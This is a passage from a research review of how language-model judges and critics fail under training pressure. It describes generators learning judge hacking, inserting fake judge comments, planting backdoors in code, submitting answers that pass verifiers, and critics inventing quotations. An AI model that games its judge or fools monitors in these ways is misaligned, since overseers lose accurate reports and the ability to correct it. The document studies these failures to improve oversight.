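People who check a model's answers can fall short in the same ways. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

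Bowman and colleagues had more hopeful results in 2022, when people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and concluded that the people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. They could use their own answer when they knew it and defer to the model when they didn't. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it doesn't require recognising a model's mistakes.

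### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Hiders in steganography try to escape detection, but most of the errors in these experiments were unintentional. To get a wrong answer accepted, a model could write several versions, run a verifier on them and submit one that passes. If the verifier has an independent 68% chance of rejecting each version, at least one of four will pass 79% of the time. Hiders do much the same when they adjust an image until a detector classifies it as a cover.

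Deliberate errors, unlike honest ones, also have to serve the generator's purpose. A planted flaw in a program has to work when the attacker triggers it and stay inactive during ordinary tests. This may be why even the strongest generators in Backdoor Code rarely did much better than 50% against the weakest verifiers. But those generators were following instructions to deceive, and Engels and colleagues point out that models trained to deceive would be a more realistic test.

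The tasks had known answers, or experts who could supply them, so researchers could count the misses. Overseers most need help where nobody has the answer, and there they can't count misses directly. Provos and Honeyman faced the same problem in their internet search, so they added images in which they had hidden messages themselves. Researchers can likewise insert errors into correct work, as *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) does with solutions to olympiad problems. But the results may be too optimistic if the inserted errors are easier to notice than those a strong generator makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore recommends testing a verifier on the generator's own errors.

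Even the test materials need checking. Xu first wrote the leaked and genuine values by hand and asked two leading language models to confirm that a single reply contained no clue to which was which. Both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could do better than chance without understanding the task. When Xu rebuilt the test with randomly assigned values, three of the original findings no longer held.

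## Judges that the generator is trained against, 2025 and 2026

Most of the generators described so far were not trained against the verifier that checked them. When developers use a language model as a judge during training, the generator answers a question several times, the judge scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge approves some wrong answers, training reinforces those too. The generator can then learn to get the judge's approval without getting better at the task, which is called judge hacking.

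A single mistaken approval can have a large effect on training. GRPO, a common training algorithm, weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of scores. If a generator gets a hard problem wrong in all eight attempts and the judge approves one of them, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.5. If the judge approves six of eight attempts on an easy problem, each approved attempt gets a weight of about 0.5.

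A hider who adjusts an image until it passes a known detector is also searching for a verifier's errors. The hider can use the detector's gradient, whereas a generator in training receives only scores. But the hider has to repeat the search for every image, while the generator learns whatever behavior earns approval and carries it over to new questions.

### Fluent wrong answers to school problems

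In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each run paired a generator with one of eight judges, for 12 pairings in all. The judge did not change during training, and it saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer.

The table shows results for the 0.5B generator. The second column gives the judge's chance, before training, of scoring a right answer above a wrong one (guessing would give 50%). The next two columns describe the generator's answers to 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps. The last column shows how much the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell during training, as a share of its starting value.

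| Judge | Judge's accuracy at the start | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Rejection rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
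| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |

By the end, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 91% of the answers, although only 25% were right. It must therefore have accepted at least 88% of the wrong ones.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes in confident prose. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B generator worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer.

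To check whether the training method was at fault, Wang repeated it with rewards based on the true answers. The 1.5B generator improved by about five percentage points. The 0.5B generator showed no clear improvement but stayed at about 32%, whereas training against five of the seven judges had reduced it to 25% or lower. The training was therefore too short or too weak to teach the smaller generator much, but the judges caused the steep falls.

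Judges that were more accurate at the start generally lost a smaller share of their rejection rate (correlation −0.69 across all 12 pairings). Size predicted this loss less well, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85%.

### Why an accurate judge can still be easy to hack

A judge can be accurate on average and still misjudge rare, strange answers, which training can make common. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a judge that did well on a fixed set of answers but failed after about 450 training iterations. Its scores stopped agreeing with those of the stronger GPT-4o, and the generator's accuracy eventually collapsed.

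Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied the same judge along with six others. Some of these judges approve absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:", even though they can compare each answer with the correct one. The researchers predicted that the generator would first exploit whichever pattern earned the most rewards at the start of training. For each pattern, they calculated

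expected rewards per step = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

If the generator produces 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The generator should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

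The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a generator exploited its judge. Choosing the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have been right in only six. The hacked judge from 2025 was more accurate overall than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the older model accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, generators exploited the hacked judge in all three runs and the older model in one of three.

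None of this happened on easy problems, where there were more right answers to reward. The researchers had also planted the patterns by fine-tuning the generator on examples. Without that fine-tuning, the generator almost never produced them and did not exploit its judge within 300 steps. The formula therefore describes which patterns training amplifies, but not how they first arise.

### Training a critic along with the generator

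Wang's generators were mostly smaller than their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge smaller than the generator. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

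With the judge alone, the generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, which made the setup a simple form of the debates that theorists had analysed. The same model learned both roles, writing a solution as the generator and attacking it as the critic. The judge read both texts and voted eight times. If six votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

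| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain of two points is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without the true answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so doesn't know when to stop training.

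### Word limits to stop the critic from hacking the judge

The critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge, whether or not its objections are right. In early experiments without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. This also ruins the generator's training. If the judge rejects all eight attempts at a problem, right and wrong answers get the same reward, and the generator learns nothing from them.

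Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason at any length in private. All three limits worked, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

The limits did not make the critic honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters that demanded a verdict against the generator. They accept some dishonesty because developers would discard the critic after training and deploy only the generator, so what matters is whether the generator's first answer is right. Kenton and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which the generator became more accurate even though its critic was exploiting the judge with spurious objections.

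The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, this judge was hacked faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, although the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic and no reply.

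Two ways of making the judge's work easier failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because it often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy then fell more quickly from that peak.

### When a judge can use a critic

In the three of five pairings where Elasky and colleagues had found a critic helpful, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the generator to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

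In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. They also became more doubtful about how much the judges were checking the critic's claims. On programming problems, one judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably approving whatever the critic said, despite instructions to check for itself.

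A judge can safely follow a good critic as long as the critic is trying to be right. Elasky and colleagues did not train any of their models, and their critics were free to agree with a solution. Kenton's critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and it dominated when there were no word limits.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment compared the two options in 2026 without training any models. It generated many answers and selected those that a weak judge scored highest. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when an untrained critic was added. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, as a substitute for training the critic, made no clear difference. In Kenton's early experiments, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ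 because choosing the best of 20 answers puts too little pressure on a frozen critic to reveal its weaknesses, while a long training run gives the generator time to find them.

### Is it the judge's lead or its own accuracy that matters?

Engels and colleagues modelled oversight as a contest decided by the difference in ability between the two sides. If this also holds for training, a judge should be safe as long as it remains much more capable than the generator. Alternatively, the judge's own errors might determine how quickly and deeply the generator hacks it, however weak the generator is.

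Kenton's experiment with the weakened judge fits both accounts. Preventing the judge from reasoning made it less accurate and also put it further behind the generator, so the faster hacking could have come from either change.

Wang designed the 12 pairings to separate the effect of a judge's own accuracy from that of its lead over the generator. The 3B judge had a larger lead over its 0.5B generator than the 7B judge had over its 1.5B generator. That larger lead should have protected the 3B judge for longer, but its generator reached the main threshold for hacking 3.5 times sooner. Across all 12 pairings, the share of its rejection rate that a judge lost correlated at −0.69 with its accuracy and −0.30 with its lead. This suggests that accuracy matters more than lead, but with so few pairings the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

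Wang's results also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the generator, the case that matters most for oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%). Its rejection rate fell by 98%, but the rejection rate of the comparison judge, which was the same size as the generator, fell by 96.5%, so there was hardly any room for a weaker judge to do worse.

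*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a better judge helps. It used medical and science questions, with a checklist of criteria for each answer. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the better judge 92%. With the better judge, rewards stayed close to the panel's scores throughout training, but the panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria that this judge newly credited.

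In Lyu's comparison of two judges, the more accurate one was easier to hack because it approved an absurd pattern that the generator sometimes produced. Accuracy alone is therefore too simple a measure of a judge's quality. Wang's finding may apply only to general-purpose models used as judges, not to models fine-tuned for judging.

### Making the judge solve the problem first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) presents evidence that a judge's lead over the generator and its general ability are not enough if the judge does not use them. A 4B model answered school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning and learned from its own verdicts on those answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

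When the judge worked out its own answers to the problems that the generator got wrong, it was right about 93% of the time. But when it saw a proposed answer, it approved 72% of the wrong ones, even when instructed to recompute the solution. It approved only 1.2% of them when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The model and the evidence were the same, so the errors came from how the judge used the evidence. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first during training prevented the hacking.

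Zhou gives a simple limit for a judge that works independently and accepts only answers that match its own. It approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong answers approved ≤ 1 − share of those problems the judge can solve.

If the judge can solve 93% of the problems, it approves at most 7% of the wrong answers. If it can solve only 20%, the limit is 80%, which offers little protection. Such a judge also rejects every right answer that it fails to reach itself. The method therefore works well for a judge with unused ability, but it can't reward a generator for solving problems the judge can't solve. On those problems, the difference in ability matters again, and a critic that points to a mistake could be more useful.

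### Frozen judges and retrained detectors

All of Wang's and Kenton's judges were frozen. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something is added to prevent this. The studies do not settle whether they are right. The 7B Qwen judge was still rejecting about half of the wrong answers when Wang's runs ended, but those runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps.

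A steganalyst who has the hider's program can use it to make labelled examples for retraining a detector. A developer who wants to retrain a judge has no such source, because a judge is needed only when some questions lack known right answers. The developer has to find out which of the generator's new answers are wrong.

A smaller supply of correct answers can still help. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that acts as both generator and judge and keeps training as a judge on labelled examples. This training did not fully stop the model from inflating its own rewards, because changes that improve its results as a generator can also make it a more lenient judge. Its designers added a penalty for approving too many failing answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correction based on audits reversed a decline that training had caused in a language model's accuracy.

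Results from steganography give reason for caution about relying on retraining. Tang and colleagues had a hider and a steganalyst take turns adapting to each other, and found that whoever knew the other's method and moved last had a great advantage. In *Backpack*, Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022) ran seven rounds in which the hider adapted to newly trained detectors. At the start, a trained detector had an error of 7.5%. After seven rounds, a detector newly trained on the hider's latest images had an error of 22% against Tang's method and 47.6%, close to guessing, against Backpack. The hider had made the images harder for that type of detector to learn to recognise, rather than only exploiting one detector's flaws.

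A wrong answer to a mathematics problem always differs from the right one, so a judge does not face the same limit. But training against one judge may also help a generator get wrong answers past others, so replacing the judge may not be enough. Zhou showed the 4B model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training. A 14B model from the same family approved 57% of the wrong answers the 4B model gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. A panel of three models from different families, which approved an answer only if all three did, approved 44% before and 55% after.
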